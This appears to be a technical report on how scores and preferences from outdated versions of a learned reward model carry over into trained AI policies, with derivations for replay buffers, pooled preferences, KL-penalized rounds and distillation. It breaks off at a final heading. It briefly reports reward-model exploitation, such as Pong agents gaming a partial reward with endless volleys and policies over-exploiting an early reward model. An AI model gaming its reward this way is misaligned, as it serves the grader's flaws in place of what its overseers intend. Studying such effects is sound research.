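# Training AI on judgments from outdated versions of a learned objective

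## What goes out of date in training on learned judgments

AI developers often cannwrite down what makes an answer good, so they build a grader that rates answers and train a second model to score well with it. The grader may be a neural network that has learned to predict human preferences, or a language model working from a written rubric. Developers revise their graders, sometimes many times within one training run, and each state of the grader between revisions is an objective version. A score or preference becomes an outdated judgment when a later version replaces the one that produced it. Outdated judgments can stay in the training data long after the revision, and any influence they leave in the finished model is carry-over.

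Reward models tend to score longer responses higher regardless of quality, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard training against a grader with this bias raised the average length of answers from Qwen3-8B, an open language model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (word fragments) on a chat benchmark. A method that rescaled the reward kept the average at 1,178.

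Suppose a developer notices the bias toward long answers halfway through training and corrects it. The old version of the objective gave a 400-word answer 2.0 points and an equally correct 90-word answer 1.0. The corrected version gives them 0.8 and 1.2. New answers now get corrected scores, but the training store still holds these two with their old scores. Whenever the training program draws them, the update still favors the long answer.

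### How a judgment reaches the model

The model in training is the policy, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$: the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The reward model is a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, $r(x,y)$. Its training material is usually preference data, that is, pairs of answers with a label for the better one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that people compare two behaviors more consistently than they score one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects comparisons to scores:

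$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Fitting the reward model makes the labels in the data as probable as possible by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over pairs with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$. In the example, the old version predicts that a labeler prefers the long answer 73% of the time, and the corrected version predicts 40%.

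The formula uses only the difference between two scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that predicted preferences therefore stay the same when the scores change by an amount that depends only on the prompt. So a retrained reward model can give scores that are all two points higher than the old model's and still predict the same preference for every pair. After that shift, a stored preference still matches the new model's, but a stored score is out of date if the training program compares it with new ones.

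Next comes reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy to raise its expected score. The usual objective has a second term:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the policy's own answers, of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. It grows as the policy drifts from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model from which training began, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The best possible policy for this objective has a closed form:

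$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

If the reference policy gives the two example answers equal probability, no other answers are possible, and $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy under the old version gives the long answer 88% of the time. Under the corrected version, it does so 31% of the time. The 88% already includes the effect of the KL penalty, which limits how far a bad score can push the policy but does not correct the score. *Controllable AI* (2026) makes this point about stale rewards in general.

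Policy-gradient methods climb toward this optimum by small steps. Leaving the KL term aside, the direction of each step is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad A(x,y) = r(x,y) - V(x)$$

where the baseline $V(x)$ is the score the policy currently earns on that prompt on average, and the advantage $A$ measures how much better than this a particular answer is. Answers with positive advantage become more likely. With the mean of the two example answers as baseline, the long one has an advantage of $+0.5$ under the old version and $-0.2$ under the corrected one.

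The expectation in this formula is taken over answers from the current policy. In on-policy training, the policy generates fresh answers, the grader scores them, and the program discards them after the update. Off-policy training also uses answers from earlier versions of the policy or from other models. Lambert (2025) observes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that exact on-policy execution slows training substantially, so practical systems for language models are nearly always slightly off-policy. Many systems for games and robots go further and draw training batches from a replay buffer, a store of past experience, because this greatly reduces the interaction they need with the environment.

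A standard correction for off-policy data multiplies each sample's contribution by the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid x)$, often with a cap, so that answers count for less if the current policy is less likely to give them than the old policy was. Because the ratio depends only on the two policies, it can correct for answers that came from an older policy but not for scores that came from an older grader.

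Two further methods train a policy without scoring its answers along the way. Direct preference optimization (DPO) solves the closed form above for $r$ and substitutes the result into the Bradley-Terry model. The reward model drops out, and the policy trains directly on preference pairs. Write $h(y)$ for $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which is positive when the policy makes an answer more likely than the reference policy does. The loss is then

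$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

In DPO, the preference labels define the objective, so correcting a separate reward model does not change what a policy learns from pairs labeled as preferring the longer answer.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In its strict form the student matches the teacher's probability for every possible next token $v$, at each position $t$ of a text:

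$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KD}} = -\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{t}\sum_{v} P_{\mathrm{teacher}}(v \mid x_{<t}) \log P_{\mathrm{student}}(v \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

In the looser and now usual sense of the word, the student trains on text the teacher wrote, and neither form involves a score.

### Four things that can be out of date

People call training data "stale" in four different situations, and a remedy for one of them usually leaves the others alone.

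The sample can be out of date because an earlier policy produced it. A fixed answer checker isolates this case, since a correct answer stays correct however old it is. In *Sampler Replay* (2026), researchers trained small Qwen models on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems, where a program can check the answers. The sampler wrote 64 batches at a time and the trainer then made 64 updates, so the answers were up to 63 updates old when the trainer used them. Although none of the judgments were outdated, the age of the samples still harmed training. On Countdown, two methods for correcting the mismatch between sampler and trainer failed until the researchers combined them with weights that shrink some of the updates. On GSM8K, only one combination improved the reward. Shrinking updates also lowers the effective learning rate, as the paper acknowledges, so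 it is uncertain how much of the benefit comes from correcting for age.

A judgment can be outdated even when the sample is new, for instance if the developer replaces the grader after scoring the sample but before updating the model. "Outdated" here means only that an earlier version of the grader gave the judgment, not that the judgment is bad. The corrected grader would give many of the same scores, and a revision can also make a grader worse.

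The grader's coverage, meaning the range of behavior it has learned to judge, can go out of date as the policy changes, even if the grader is never revised and no scores are stored. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain why in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the reward-model parameters that best fit human preferences on answers from the initial policy, and $\theta^*$ those that fit best on answers from the current one. On current answers, $\theta^\circ$ can at most fit as well as $\theta^*$, and in general it does so only at the first update. More labels on the initial policy's answers do not close the gap. The argument assumes that no setting of the reward model reproduces human judgment exactly, which seems safe. Their remedy keeps the original labels, which are still usable, and gives more weight to pairs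 of answers that the current policy would be likely to write. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) addresses the same shift by adapting the reward model to the policy's latest responses during training.

Christiano and colleagues had already seen this problem in the video game Pong. When their reward predictor learned only from comparisons gathered at the start of training, it captured only part of the true reward, and some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. These agents played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

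Finally, numbers that the training program computes from scores can lag behind the scores. Reward centering, one of the stabilizing tricks in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, subtracts the average score of the current policy's answers from each reward, and that average moves whenever the grader or the policy changes. The 90-word answer from earlier has a corrected score of 1.2. If the program still subtracts an average of 1.5 computed under the old version, instead of the current average of 1.0, the advantage is $-0.3$ instead of $+0.2$. The update then discourages the kind of answer that the correction was supposed to favor, even though the answer and its score are both current.

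Sampling priorities also go out of date, though less visibly. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) introduced a buffer that replays surprising experiences more often. It measures surprise by the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between the agent's value estimate for a situation and the value implied by the reward and the next situation. The buffer stores the last error calculated for each experience. *Actor Prioritized Experience Replay* (2022) notes that the buffer updates this error only when it replays the experience. An experience that was unsurprising under an old reward therefore keeps its low priority and is rarely replayed, even if it would be very informative under the new reward.

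Some lag in derived quantities can help. The method in *Policy as Data* (2026) stores training labels that it computes from a critic, a network that estimates how good each action is. A buffer that held only the latest round of labels was not the best on any of five simulated robot tasks. Larger buffers helped substantially on one task and moderately on another, and made little difference on the other three. *Policy as Data* suggests that averaging recent labels reduces noise until the oldest become too stale.

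The table gives one case for each condition alone, then the opening example some updates after the correction.

| Case | Sample | Judgment | Coverage | Derived quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed checker marks answers from an earlier policy; the baseline is fresh | old | current | current | current |
| The grader changes just after scoring fresh answers; the program recomputes the baseline | current | outdated | current | current |
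| An unchanged reward model scores a new style of answer | current | current | behind | current |
| Fresh answers get corrected scores, but the baseline comes from the old version | current | current | current | behind |
| Answers in the store keep their length-biased scores and advantages | old | outdated | current | behind |

### Where old judgments persist

Learned judgments go out of date most directly in the replay buffers used in reinforcement learning. Each item in a buffer records a situation, an action and a reward, and a reward from a learned grader comes from the version in use when it was recorded. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, name this as a cause of unstable learning in preference-based training of simulated robots. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes teams of agents whose reward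 weights changed after every episode while their buffer held 5,000 episodes, so a single batch could mix rewards computed with weights from up to 5,000 episodes. The changing part of the reward was only about 5% of the size of the base reward, and the paper attributes the failure of training to the changes rather than their size. But the agents' objective would have kept changing even without a buffer, so it remains unclear how much the buffer contributed to the failure.

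Developers also save scores in ordinary files, because producing them takes computing time. In rejection sampling, a typical use, the policy generates several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the policy on the best. The code that accompanies Lambert's book generates and scores the answers once, and later runs reuse the results as long as the settings for generation and scoring stay the same. This rule is sensible if the settings identify the version of the objective. But if a provider updated a commercial judge model without changing its name, later runs would reuse scores from the old version.

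Preference datasets can stay in use much longer than either. Rafailov and colleagues note that practitioners would like to reuse public datasets instead of gathering new preferences, and DPO makes this easy. Many popular datasets, starting with UltraFeedback, contain no human labels because a strong language model picked the preferred responses. Lambert mentions that such judges are known to favor longer responses and text that resembles their own. These biases stay in the dataset's labels even if the judge later changes. Old pairs can also affect training indirectly, through a new reward model trained on them. Its scores will have recent dates but still reproduce the old preferences.

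There is good evidence for keeping old pairs when the labeler's standard stays fixed. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of collecting preferences, fitting a reward model and training a policy. Pooling the preference data from all rounds produced better policies than using only the latest round. But the same fixed model with 7 billion parameters, standing in for human labelers, labeled the pairs in every round. The old pairs therefore contained old samples but no outdated judgments, so the result doesn't show what happens when the labeler's standard changes.

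Text generated by older models reflects past graders' judgments without recording them. After rejection sampling under the length-biased grader, the fine-tuning file contains the 400-word answer but no record of why it was chosen. Distillation has the same effect on a larger scale, since a teacher that learned to be wordy writes wordy training text. Relabeling, which means recomputing stored scores or preferences with the current grader, doesn't work here because there is no stored score to replace, so someone would have to grade the text from scratch. Lambert reports that the developers of two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, built preference pairs by taking the preferred answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. Such pairs pass on the larger model's habits, regardless of which graders shaped those habits.

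Emptying all four stores would still leave the trained weights. A policy that has learned to write 400-word answers starts the next round of training with that tendency, and if it also serves as the new reference policy, the KL penalty discourages moving away from it. Wolf and colleagues compared ways of starting each round. Returning to the original fine-tuned model was the most robust, and continuing from the last policy was the worst. Once that policy had over-exploited an early reward model, it did not recover, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of earlier policies brought steady improvement but did not catch up with returning to the original model. The researchers attributed part of the failure to falling entropy, meaning the policy's answers had become too uniform for it to explore new ones, so the results don't measure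 carry-over alone. The experiment also used a small policy of 410 million parameters, but it shows that training with a better grader does not automatically undo what a policy learned from a worse one.

### Why Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods

Christiano and colleagues had to handle a changing reward because their method updated the reward predictor while the policy was training on it. Three processes ran at the same time: the agent acted and learned from predicted rewards, people compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long, and the reward predictor trained on the comparisons so far. Any reinforcement learning algorithm could in principle have used the predictions, but they wanted one that is robust to changes in the reward. They chose policy-gradient methods, which others had already applied successfully to problems with changing rewards. They used advantage actor-critic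 (A2C) for Atari games and trust region policy optimization (TRPO) for simulated robots.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" says little about why A2C and TRPO suit a changing reward, but a comparison with value-based methods, the main alternative, makes the reason fairly clear. Value-based methods learn to estimate the total future reward that follows each action. They build each estimate from rewards and other estimates, usually with batches from a replay buffer. When the reward predictor changes, the buffer still holds old rewards, and all the estimates are based on them. A2C and TRPO are on-policy, so each update uses recent behavior and recent predictions, and the program then discards both. Lee and colleagues explain the choice of these algorithms as a way to soften the effects of a changing reward.

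On-policy training gave only partial protection. Both algorithms normally also learn a baseline, which needs time to adjust after the predictor changes. TRPO keeps each new policy close to the last, which can leave too little exploration when the reward is changing, so the researchers tuned its bonus for varied behavior. They also rescaled the predicted rewards to zero mean and constant spread, since comparisons do not fix the level of a score. In the Atari experiments, they trained the predictor for 200 passes over the initial comparisons before the agent began to learn, to lower the risk of "irreversibly learning a bad policy" from an untrained predictor. This precaution protects the agent's weights, which keep the effects of earlier rewards even under on-policy training.

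On-policy training also needs a lot of experience, because it uses each piece only briefly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes how later researchers got value-based methods to work, in several cases by relabeling the replay buffer whenever the reward model changed. Policy gradients meanwhile became the usual choice for fine-tuning language models. In the original system, the agent's experience was used only briefly, but the reward predictor kept learning from earlier comparisons. In the Atari experiments, it used only the latest 3,000 of about 5,500 labels, so that new ones kept enough weight. Earlier labels don't become outdated as long as the people making the comparisons keep to the same standard.

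## What a policy trained on mixed versions optimizes, in theory

A policy trained on judgments from several objective versions optimizes a blend of them, and the kind of blend depends on how the old judgments reach it. Replaying old scores averages them. Pooling preferences averages the preference probabilities instead, which can reverse the outcome. Successive rounds of KL-penalized training add the rewards together, and imitating older models mixes their outputs. The derivations assume that training reaches its optimum and that the trained model can treat each response separately. They start from published theorems, which are cited where they are used. The extension to several objective versions, the imitation result and all uncited examples are original to this report.

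### Replayed scores

Q-learning, the best-known value-based method, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward that follows action $a$ in situation $s$. In its tabular form, every pair $(s,a)$ has its own entry. When the program draws a stored experience with reward $r$ and next situation $s'$, it moves the entry a small step toward a target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big)$$

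Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) proved in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* that if all draws come from a fixed store, the table converges to the optimal values of an environment where each next situation follows an action as often as it does in the store. An action missing from the store keeps its initial value.

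Their theorem assumes one reward function. Suppose instead that the store holds scores from several versions, that version $k$ gives the pair the score $r_k(s,a)$, and that a share $w_k(s,a)$ of the draws for this pair carry that version's score. The update is linear in $r$, so the entry settles where the average step is zero:

$$Q(s,a) = \bar r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big], \qquad \bar r(s,a) = \sum_k w_k(s,a)\, r_k(s,a)$$

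The agent therefore behaves as if its reward were the average $\bar r$. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) similarly proves that least-squares regression on scores that depend on an unrecorded factor returns the average score.

Suppose actions A and B each end the episode. The old version scores A at 1.0 and the new version scores it at 0.2, while both score B at 0.5. If the old version scores a fraction $w$ of A's samples, A's effective score is $0.2 + 0.8w$. This exceeds 0.5 when $w$ is above 37.5%, so A can still score higher than B when most of its scores come from the new version.

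The blend can also favor an action that neither version ranks first. Suppose the old version scores actions A, B and C at 1.0, 0 and 0.75, and the new version scores them at 0, 1.0 and 0.75. If the two versions are weighted equally, the average scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75, so the agent picks C.

Because training uses the scores without rescaling them, a change of units matters as much as a change of standards. Suppose a developer switches from a 0–10 scale to a 0–1 scale without changing any rankings. A response that used to score 4 now scores 0.4. If 10% of its samples were scored on the old scale, its effective score is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.76, which is higher than that of a better response scored 0.7 on the new scale only.

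The share of old data differs by action, so the overall fraction in a buffer can be misleading. If an old score was too high, the agent corrects it fairly quickly because it keeps choosing the action and collecting new scores. If the old score was too low, the agent rarely chooses the action, so the correction takes longer. Suppose A has 100 old samples, the agent picks the action with the higher estimated value 95% of the time and chooses at random otherwise, and its estimates keep up with the averages. A falls below B after 167 new samples, or about 170 visits. Now replace A with an action that the old version scored at 0.2 and the new one scores at 0.9. This action needs only 76 new samples to overtake B, but the agent tries it on just 2.5% of visits, so collecting them takes about 3,000 visits. Discarding the buffer's oldest entries limits this delay.

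All of this depends on the squared error. Training on absolute error would return the median, and A would need more than half its labels to be old. Losses built on exponentials react more strongly to high scores. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, train language models on groups of responses to the same prompt with such a loss. It is the gap between an exponential average and an ordinary average of $R = r - \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the reward adjusted for drift:

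$$\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{R/\beta}\big] - \mathbb{E}[R]$$

The gap is zero exactly when $R$ is the same for all responses, which is true only at the KL-penalized optimum. If large groups mix scores from several versions, the minimum moves to $\pi \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \sum_k w_k e^{r_k/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$ and equal reference probabilities, A becomes more likely than B once 21% of A's labels are old. This problem does not arise in Zhang and Zhang's experiments because their rewards come from automatic answer checks.

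### Pooled preferences

A developer who fits one reward model to old and new preference pairs gets a different kind of average. Take a single pair of responses, A and B. Let $\Delta_k$ be version $k$'s score gap in favor of A, and let $w_k$ be that version's share of the labels. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, A wins with probability

$$\bar p = \sum_k w_k\, \sigma(\Delta_k)$$

The fitted gap $\hat\Delta$ minimizes $-\bar p \log \sigma(\hat\Delta) - (1-\bar p)\log\big(1-\sigma(\hat\Delta)\big)$. The derivative of this expression is $\sigma(\hat\Delta) - \bar p$, so the minimum lies at

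$$\hat\Delta = \log \frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}$$

The fitted gap is thus the log-odds of the averaged probability, not the average of the gaps. Suppose 30% of the labels come from an old version with a gap of $+4$ and the rest from a new version with a gap of $-1$. The weighted average gap is $+0.5$, in favor of A. The probabilities of choosing A are 98.2% and 26.9%, with a weighted average of 48.3%, so the fitted gap is about $-0.07$, slightly in favor of B.

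The reversal happens because a probability cannot exceed 1, however strong the preference. In this example, raising the old gap from 4 to 400 would add less than two percentage points to A's old win rate and would not change the outcome. Old labels must make up 32% of the total to put A ahead, compared with only 20% if the gaps were averaged. Pooled preferences therefore protect fairly well against a few extreme old judgments, but less well against many mild ones.

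DPO fits the same loss, with $\beta[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]$ in place of the score gap, so the labels determine the policy's odds directly:

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A small $\beta$ magnifies small differences. With $\beta = 0.1$ and equal reference probabilities, the policy in the example gives A 34% of the time, while a policy trained on the averaged gap of $+0.5$ would give A 99% of the time.

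Many AI judges almost always pick the higher-scoring response. Their labels then don't reflect the size of the score gap, and $\bar p$ is the share of labels from versions that score A higher. For a single pair, the fitted preference matches that of whichever version supplied most of the labels. If 30% of the labels come from an old version that favors A and the rest from a new version that favors B, the fitted gap is $\log(0.3/0.7) = -0.85$, however strongly the old version favored A. Deterministic labels from one version alone would push the fitted gap toward infinity, so a small share of contradictory old labels can unintentionally limit its size.

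### Three or more responses

With more than two responses, the pairwise log-odds usually don't fit any single set of scores, so the reward model can only approximate them. Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out how it does this when there is hidden context, meaning anything that affects a label but isn't in the reward model's input. Their examples include who did the labeling, which of two criteria the labeler applied, and the date of the comparison. An unrecorded objective version also fits this definition.

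According to the theorem, the fitted reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure named after a voting rule. A response's Borda count is its probability of winning a comparison with another response, averaged over the other responses and the hidden context. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can assign any score to any response.

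The proof starts from the condition that holds at the minimum of the loss. Leaving out a small regularization term, it is, for every response $a$,

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(\hat u(a) - \hat u(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} \bar p(a,c)$$

where $\hat u$ is the fitted score and $\bar p(a,c)$ is the share of labels that favor $a$ over $c$. The right side is the response's total win rate in the data. The left side is the win rate that the fitted scores predict, and it grows with $\hat u(a)$. A response with more wins in the data must therefore get a higher fitted score.

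The top-ranked answer can therefore differ from the one preferred by the version that supplies most of the labels. Suppose the corrected version supplies 60% of the labels and ranks a short answer first, a medium one second and a long one last. The old version supplies 40% and ranks medium first, then long, then short. Each version always labels according to its ranking. The short answer wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. The medium answer wins 40% against the short one and 100% against the long one, so it ranks first with an average of 70%. If the long answer were not in the dataset, the short one would rank first.

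Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with a similar result, which also works as a case of three objective versions:

| Response | Score in 60% of labels | Score in 30% | Score in 10% | Average score | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| b | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| c | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

Response a has by far the highest average score and wins a majority of its comparisons with each rival, yet the reward model ranks b first. (These counts include a tie of each response with itself, which doesn't affect the order.)

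The same authors prove that a response's Borda count is also its percentile among all responses, averaged over contexts. So if the labels are deterministic, a version influences the fit only through its rankings, and rescaling its scores has no effect. With replayed scores, by contrast, changing the scale from 0–10 to 0–1 did damage on its own.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) points out that a fitted reward model also depends on the policy that generated its training pairs, because each score is an implicit comparison with the other responses in the data. Adding new pairs can therefore change how the old labels affect the reward model, even if those labels stay the same.

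Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled preferences rank responses by their average score when the hidden context acts like random noise that is independent and identically distributed across responses. Deliberate revisions seldom meet this condition. Correcting a length bias, for example, lowers the scores of long answers and leaves short ones alone, so the differences between versions depend on length. In general, no method can recover the average score from comparisons that don't record the context. The proof uses two response pairs. The score gap in the first is $+3$ half of the time and $-1$ otherwise, while in the second it is $+1$ or $-3$ with equal probability. The average gaps have opposite signs, but both pairs produce labels split evenly between the responses.

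The paper also tested the theory in a small synthetic problem, where the learned scores closely followed the Borda count and departed from the average score. Another test, with the open 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2, pooled labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness. On prompts designed to extract harmful answers, a reward model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one 3.7% of the time. The rate was 52.4% for a model trained only on helpfulness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. This is fairly similar to mixing two objective versions in one dataset, although the labels differed in subject rather than age.

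The researchers got this result only after relabeling half of the data with the opposite criterion. In the original dataset, most of the harmlessness labels were for prompts written to provoke harm, and reward models learned to apply each criterion to its own kind of prompt. Similarly, if old judgments cover only certain topics, the reward model may keep the old standard on those topics and use the new one elsewhere, instead of averaging the two.

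### Repeated training with a KL penalty

Developers often train a model in rounds, and use the result of one round as the reference policy for the next. The first section gave the optimum for one round. Write $\pi_k$ for the policy after round $k$, $r_k$ for the reward used in that round and $\beta_k$ for the strength of the penalty. If each reference is the previous policy, then

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{k-1}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r_k(x,y)/\beta_k\big)$$

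and substituting each round into the next gives

$$\pi_K(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(x,y)/\beta_k\Big)$$

Zhang and Zhang prove that, when the reward is constant, $T$ rounds with penalty $\beta$ are equivalent to one round with penalty $\beta/T$. The same mathematics applies when the reward changes from round to round. Refreshing the reference under a constant reward only lets the policy move further in the same direction, but when the reward changes, every past reward stays in the exponent with its original weight, which is larger for rounds with a weaker penalty.

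Suppose that $\pi_0$ gives A and B equal probability and that $\beta = 1$. The first round uses an old version with a gap of $+2$ in favor of A, and the second uses a corrected version with a gap of $-1$. If the second round uses the first round's policy as its reference, the gaps sum to $+1$ and the final policy chooses A 73% of the time. If the second round returns to $\pi_0$ as its reference, only the new gap counts and A's share is 27%. Training that refreshes the reference every round needs three rounds with the corrected version to reach 27%.

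Even when the new reward outweighs the old one, the old one remains, and it has its full effect wherever the new version scores two responses equally. If an old grader scored answers higher for opening with a compliment and the new one scores them the same with or without it, more rounds with the new grader won't weaken the old preference.

If training goes back to $\pi_0$ every time, the policy cannot build on earlier progress. In Zhang and Zhang's experiments on mathematical reasoning, refreshing the reference regularly raised the average score on five benchmarks from 32.96 to 46.58. In *Leverage the Average*, Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020) show that in reinforcement learning over many steps, a KL penalty implicitly averages the value estimates from successive iterations. They treat this as a strength and derive a performance bound that grows linearly with the length of the task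 instead of quadratically. Averaging makes sense if the estimates are noisy versions of the same quantity, but after a change of objective it retains values that are no longer wanted.

A compromise is to use a geometric mixture of the two references, $\pi_{k-1}^{1-\alpha}\,\pi_0^{\alpha}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the original policy. A developer can get the same effect by splitting the KL penalty between the two policies in those proportions. The optimum then satisfies

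$$\log \frac{\pi_k}{\pi_0} = (1-\alpha)\,\log \frac{\pi_{k-1}}{\pi_0} + \frac{r_k}{\beta_k} + \text{const}$$

and after $K$ rounds

$$\pi_K(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} (1-\alpha)^{K-k}\, r_k(x,y)/\beta_k\Big)$$

Each new round multiplies the weight of every earlier reward by $1-\alpha$, so these weights decay exponentially. With $\alpha = 0.1$, an old reward loses half its weight in about seven rounds and 95% in about 29.

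Existing algorithms use this kind of mixture. In Nash-MD, a method from Munos and colleagues, the policy learns to win comparisons against a geometric mixture of its initial and current versions, which lets it converge to an equilibrium without storing all the policies in between. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) gives an update for conversations in which the initial policy has weight $\eta_t\alpha$ in round $t$, where $\eta_t$ is the step size and $\alpha$ is a penalty coefficient. This implies that earlier contributions are multiplied by $1-\eta_t\alpha$ each round. The forgetting is a by-product, since neither method was designed for a changing objective.

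The table continues the example with gaps of $+2$ and $-1$ and shows how often the policy chooses A.

| Reference policy in each round | After the old round | After one new round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous policy | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| Equal mixture of previous and original policy | 88% | 50% | 27% | 18% |
| Original policy | 88% | 27% | 27% | 27% |

The mixture ends up below 27% because the new rewards also partly accumulate. If the gap stays at $-1$, A's share approaches 12%.

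Old rewards can also influence the policy through the KL reference, even when every stored score is up to date. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, proposes penalizing drift from the sampler, the earlier policy that generated each stored response. The optimum for responses from sampler $\mu$ is proportional to $\mu\,e^{r/\beta}$. If $\mu$ was optimized for an old reward with the same $\beta$ and reference policy $\pi_0$, this optimum is proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{(r_{\mathrm{old}}+r)/\beta}$. Relabeling the buffer updates $r$, but $r_{\mathrm{old}}$ remains in $\mu$. Zhang also proves that different samplers have different optima even when they share one reward, so training on responses from several samplers produces a compromise that depends on how often each appears.

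### Imitation of older models

When a student model trains on text from several older policies, there are no scores left to average. Let $\lambda_k$ be the share of responses to a prompt that policy $\pi_k$ wrote, and let $m = \sum_k \lambda_k \pi_k$ be the resulting mixture. The usual training loss splits into two parts:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim m}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = H(m) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(m \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

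The entropy $H(m)$ does not depend on the student, and the KL divergence is zero only when $\pi_\theta = m$. The best student therefore reproduces each older policy's answers in proportion to that policy's share of the mixture.

This differs from a policy trained on the average of the old rewards. If each older policy is the KL-penalized optimum for its own reward, with the same $\pi_0$ and $\beta$, then averaging the rewards amounts to taking a geometric mean of the policies. A response is likely under the geometric mean only if every policy gives it reasonable probability, whereas it can be likely under the mixture $m$ if just one policy gives it high probability.

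In the earlier example, an old version scores three responses at 1.0, 0 and 0.75, and a new version scores them at 0, 1.0 and 0.75. Two older policies, one optimal for each version with $\beta = 0.25$ and equal reference probabilities, each write half of the training text.

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the old version | 72% | 1% | 27% |
| Optimal for the new version | 1% | 72% | 27% |
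| Trained on averaged rewards | 21% | 21% | 58% |
| Student that imitates both | 37% | 37% | 27% |

The acceptable compromise, C, is the most common answer under averaged rewards but the student's least common answer, because the student has kept both sets of behaviors and switches between them.

How the student switches between teachers depends on the type of distillation. A student trained on whole texts tends to stick with one teacher within an answer, because a first sentence typical of one teacher makes that teacher's next sentence more likely. In the strict form of distillation, the student may instead match the average of both teachers' next-token probabilities on a common set of texts, and then it can change teachers halfway through an answer. Suppose one teacher always writes XX and the other always writes YY, and each would write its own letter second even if the first letter were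 the other teacher's. A student trained on whole texts writes XX half the time and YY half the time. A student trained on the averaged probabilities writes XX, XY, YX and YY a quarter of the time each, provided the common texts include both first letters.

Filtering adds the preferences of whichever grader selected the answers. If a policy gives A and B equal probability and a grader that favors A keeps the best of four answers, A makes up $1 - 0.5^4 = 94\%$ of the saved answers. A student trained on them learns to write A 94% of the time, even if the grader only slightly preferred it.

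### Where the formulas break

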